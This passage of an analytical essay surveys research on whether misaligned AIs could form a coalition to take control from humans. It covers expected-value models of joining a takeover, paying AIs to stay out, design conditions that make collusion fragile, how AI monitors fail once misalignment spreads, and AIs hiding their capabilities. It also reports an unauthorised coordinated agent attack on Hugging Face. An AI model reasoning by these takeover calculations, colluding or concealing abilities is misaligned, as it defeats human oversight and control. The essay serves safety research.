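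Threats made during the negotiations could also do harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests a way to limit the damage. A negotiating agent receives a substitute goal and responds to threats against that goal as it would to threats against what it was originally meant to protect. A threat aimed at the substitute has the same influence on the bargain, but carrying it out does no real harm. This method makes a breakdown less harmful but doesn't determine who should get what.

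An AI would want to verify that its partners share its aims and that none of them has already made a deal with humans. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that LLM agents could make commitments based on their values, without revealing their code, but it leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles.

Humans can influence some of the answers. According to *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, an AI that lets humans shut down or alter it and its successors seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't allow this. Training AIs to accept correction might therefore block one route to a coalition, if the training worked.

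### Whether to join

Suppose that an AI is considering joining a coalition that plans to take control from humans. It thinks that the attempt has a 0.6 probability of success. Success would bring it a share worth 5, and failure would cost it 5, perhaps because humans would shut it down. If it stays out and receives no reward, it gets 0. Joining is worth

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.

Now suppose humans offer the AI something worth 2 to stay out. If it believes them, it should accept. If it thinks there is only a 0.4 probability that they will deliver, the offer is worth 0.8, and it should join the coalition. It should accept only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to keep their word.

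This calculation assumes that the other AIs will hand over the promised share. If the AI thinks they will do so with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave it with nothing, joining is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 0.4. A binding promise would raise this to 1.

| | Human offer fully believed (worth 2) | Human offer believed with probability 0.4 (worth 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs' promise binding (joining worth 1)** | Stays out | Joins |
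| **AIs' promise believed with probability 0.8 (joining worth 0.4)** | Stays out | Stays out |

If an AI trusts the humans, a binding promise among the AIs makes no difference to its decision, because even a guaranteed share from the coalition is worth less than the humans' offer. The promise changes the decision only when the AI doubts that the humans will honor their offer, which means the humans have a commitment problem too.

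Binding promises could also stop members from deserting, which would make success more likely. If the probability of success is *p*, joining is worth 10*p* − 5. When *p* is above 0.7, that is more than a fully believed offer of 2.

The timing of the offer also matters. If humans can pay only when they remain in control, and the coalition has a 0.6 probability of winning even without this AI, the AI has a 0.4 probability of being paid, so the offer is worth 0.8 to it even if it trusts the humans completely.

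### Why AIs might side with each other

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that powerful rivals can exclude a weaker party because they communicate better with each other than with it. In its example, a member of a tribe offers to help one colonial power trap another. The offer is attractive, but the two powers meet far more often than either meets the tribe, so the second power learns of the scheme and makes the first a better offer. The two then settle at the tribe's expense.

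This is mostly an argument that AIs could agree in time on a division. The post also addresses verification, arguing that as AIs get better at reasoning they will come to reason alike, so each could predict the others' choices without talking to them. But AIs that reason alike may still want different things.

The argument assumes that the AIs would gain more from each other than from humans. In the story, the tribe has little to offer and asks for little in return. Humans who still controlled the chips, the power supply and the off-switch would have much more to bargain with. The post also assumes that none of the AIs cares about humans. A commenter disputes this and predicts two coalitions instead. AIs that partly share human goals would side with humanity, and the rest would unite against them out of necessity, as the Axis powers did against the Allies.

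The historical examples show only that both patterns are possible. Which one a particular set of AIs would follow depends on how their goals differ.

### Would competition keep AIs apart?

The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 blog post, he argues that competition already limits the harm that powerful organisations do, because armies restrain other armies and workers can leave a bad employer. He expects many suppliers to offer AIs of similar ability that improve gradually, so an AI that turned on its owners would face other AIs. He finds it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system.

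Hanson's argument rests mainly on outside options: a firm can replace an AI that stops serving it, and people can turn to a competitor. He assumes that the competitors will not join forces, which is the point in dispute. The post gives little reason to think that their goals would keep them apart or that they would fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Allied AIs could also harm humans without merging into one system, just as two firms can fix prices without becoming one.

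Hanson wrote that the machine learning systems of the time did not seem remotely inclined to mount a coup. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 later showed that large numbers of agents can work together on something their developer did not authorise. But all of those agents came from OpenAI, so the attack is little evidence of whether AIs from competing firms would cooperate.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models the competition argument formally. A misaligned AI, much stronger than humans, chooses whether to trade with them or steal from them. If it takes too much, people move to a rival's territory, which reduces the first AI's future income. Even when people cannot leave, the AI takes only part of what they make, because they can threaten to produce no more than they need to survive. The option to leave no longer protects people if the rival AIs agree to take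 equally from everyone, and both protections require humans to make something the AIs want.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what happens as AI stops needing human help. In its model, humans and an AI bargain over resources, and the AI would lose some fraction of its output without human help. Competition between AIs for human partners can raise the human share no higher than that fraction. Suppose humans need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI would lose only a twentieth of its output without them, no amount of competition could get them a tenth.

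### Designing AIs that find it hard to collude

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can prevent AIs from colluding by choosing carefully how they are set up. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later post that adapts part of his report, lists conditions that make collusion fragile:

- The scheme requires many participants, and a single defector can ruin it.
- The AIs have different histories and conflicting objectives.
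- They can communicate only through limited channels.
- They make one-off decisions and see little of what the others do.
- They do not share knowledge of their strategic situation.

Drexler points out that developers have practical reasons to create most of these conditions anyway. They can ask several different systems to propose answers, have others look for mistakes, and give each system only the information it needs.

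Suppose a scheme works only if every system keeps quiet, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so. Five systems would all keep quiet 77 per cent of the time, but fifty would only about 8 per cent of the time. If all fifty were copies that always made the same choice, however, the figure would be 95 per cent. Adding more systems therefore makes the scheme less likely to work only if their choices can differ.

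This approach gives detailed answers about the temptation to break a deal and the difficulty of verifying that others are keeping it. An AI that knows of a rival's mistakes has a reason to report them, and an AI that cannot observe its partners cannot easily tell whether they are keeping a deal. When decisions are one-off, there is also no prospect of future dealings, which could otherwise hold a secret agreement together.

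The approach assumes that developers will create the right conditions and can maintain them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were also supposed to be working in isolation. Drexler's argument mainly concerns systems that answer questions, so it is less reassuring about agents that act for long periods and can find their own ways to communicate.

Using AIs to supervise other AIs can also fail if too many of the supervisors are misaligned. Mohseni considers a population in which aligned AIs leave some resources for humans, while misaligned ones keep everything and use it to spread. Suppose that aligned AIs leave a tenth of their resources, and that monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 40 per cent of what those AIs have. Misaligned AIs then expect to lose a fifth of their resources, which is more than they save by leaving nothing, so they die out. But if the monitors come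 from the same population and misaligned monitors catch nobody, the expected loss shrinks as misalignment spreads. Once more than half the population is misaligned, the misaligned AIs take over.

### Bargains between humans and AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's explanations of war to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power, and argues that misjudgments of strength and shifts in power are especially likely to prevent a deal.

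AI capabilities are hard to measure, and neither side would have an earlier human–AI war to learn from. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and the winner would take the rest. If each side thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each expects fighting to yield 48 per cent of the original stakes, and both would prefer an equal split. If each puts its chance at 65 per cent, each expects 52 per cent, and no split can satisfy both.

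Rapid progress in AI would also make long-term promises hard to believe, because AIs might soon be strong enough to demand new terms. Some compromises would themselves shift power. For example, an AI would weaken its bargaining position in every later negotiation by accepting an off-switch, as humans would by letting an AI improve itself.

These arguments deal with verification and temptation between humans and AIs, but not with whether the AIs would stay united. Goldstein suggests that AIs could hold votes, pool money and launch cyberattacks against members that defected, and says that the analysis applies equally to a single AI, a group of copies or a union of different AIs. But a union of different AIs would face the same problems internally. If one member were improving much faster than the rest, the others would have reason to fear the terms it would demand after victory, and might prefer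 to stop it while they still could.

In Mohseni's model, humans can halt AI progress when they expect a later deal to leave them worse off. As with the rising and declining states, either a binding promise by the stronger side or enough concern for the weaker one would prevent a needless halt. Mohseni recommends building ways to hold AIs to their promises while humans can still halt progress, because humans would negotiate any later arrangement from a weaker position.

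The threat to halt makes verification harder, though. If humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned AI might hide its abilities to avoid being stopped. Humans who discovered an AI hiding its abilities could therefore not infer that it was misaligned.

Mohseni also shows why commitment may not be enough once an AI no longer needs humans. In the model, the AI's concern for humans has weight α and its own goal has weight 1 − α, so α is on a different scale from *w*. Capability is how much the AI can produce for its own goal with all the resources. If humans need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before, α must be at least 0.61 when capability is 10 and at least 0.94 when it is 100. The figures depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 1 as the AI gets better at using resources, provided it can always use more. If its goal is easier to satisfy,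 much less concern may be enough.

### Paying AIs to stay out

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes giving AIs a better outside option. Humans would promise large rewards to AIs that could have helped a takeover but cooperated with humans instead, and would pay them after solving alignment and becoming much richer. Humans would also immediately pay AIs that admitted to being misaligned. They could not simply reward these admissions in training, because that would teach every AI to make them, whether or not they were true.

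The proposal gives a condition for an AI to side with humans:

*Cp* > (*T* − *C*)*d* + *A*(1 − *p*).

Here *C* is the value of the human reward, *T* is the value of an AI takeover, and *A* is any extra reward from other AIs after a takeover. *p* is the probability that humans win even if this AI works against them, and *d* is how much its opposition increases the probability of a takeover.

Suppose *C* is 2, *T* is 10 and *p* is 0.7, and other AIs offer nothing extra. If the AI can change the result by only 5 percentage points, the left-hand side is 1.4 and the right-hand side is 0.4, so it cooperates. It would narrowly cooperate even if it thought humans had only a 0.4 probability of paying. But if it could change the result by 20 percentage points, the right-hand side would be 1.6, and it would side with the AIs even if it fully trusted the humans.

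Humans would therefore have to offer the most to the AIs that could do the most damage. Competing offers from other AIs have the same effect. In the 5-point case, an extra offer worth 4 from them also raises the right-hand side to 1.6 and changes the AI's choice. According to the proposal, humans would have little reason to give an AI more than 1 per cent of the future for raising their chance of winning by 1 per cent.

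The proposal deals directly with what an AI gains by joining. It also addresses how far the AIs' goals diverge, by suggesting that developers vary the goals that successive generations might form early in training. An AI that expected its successors to want something else would gain less from helping them take over. The proposal depends on humans being able to find out later which AIs cooperated, and it works best with AIs that gain little from resources beyond a certain point.

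It also compares how far AIs could trust humans with how far they could trust each other. An AI of about human level might more easily trust humans it can talk to than unknown future AIs that have promised it nothing. More advanced AIs that exist at the same time might communicate secretly and prove their commitments by changing their own code, so humans could lose this advantage as AIs improve.

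*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes another way to give AIs something to lose. AIs could own assets and trade through legal entities called A-corps, and courts could confiscate their assets if they misbehaved. AIs that benefited from trade would have their own reason to oppose rogue AIs. In the joining decision above, an AI with assets worth 3 that it would forfeit if the coalition failed would lose 8 instead of 5. Joining would then be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.2, so the AI would stay out even without a special offer. The article acknowledges the worry that an AI could also use its assets to prepare a takeover. A-corps would deter AIs best if they could not easily use their property to gain power.

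If humans promise to reward a misaligned AI later for helping them defeat the coalition, their position is like Sam's once the roof was on. After the coalition's defeat, they would have little immediate reason to spend resources on the AI. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that AIs have no way to deal with humans who break their side of a bargain.

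The compensation proposal includes written commitments, a dedicated fund and prompt payment to AIs that admit to being misaligned, all of which are meant to make the promise more credible. Its other reasons to expect payment are that it would cost little in a much richer world and that many people would feel morally obliged to pay. Humans also have a reason to protect their reputation for keeping promises while they still need help from other AIs. That reason disappears once they no longer need that help, which may be when the largest payments fall due.
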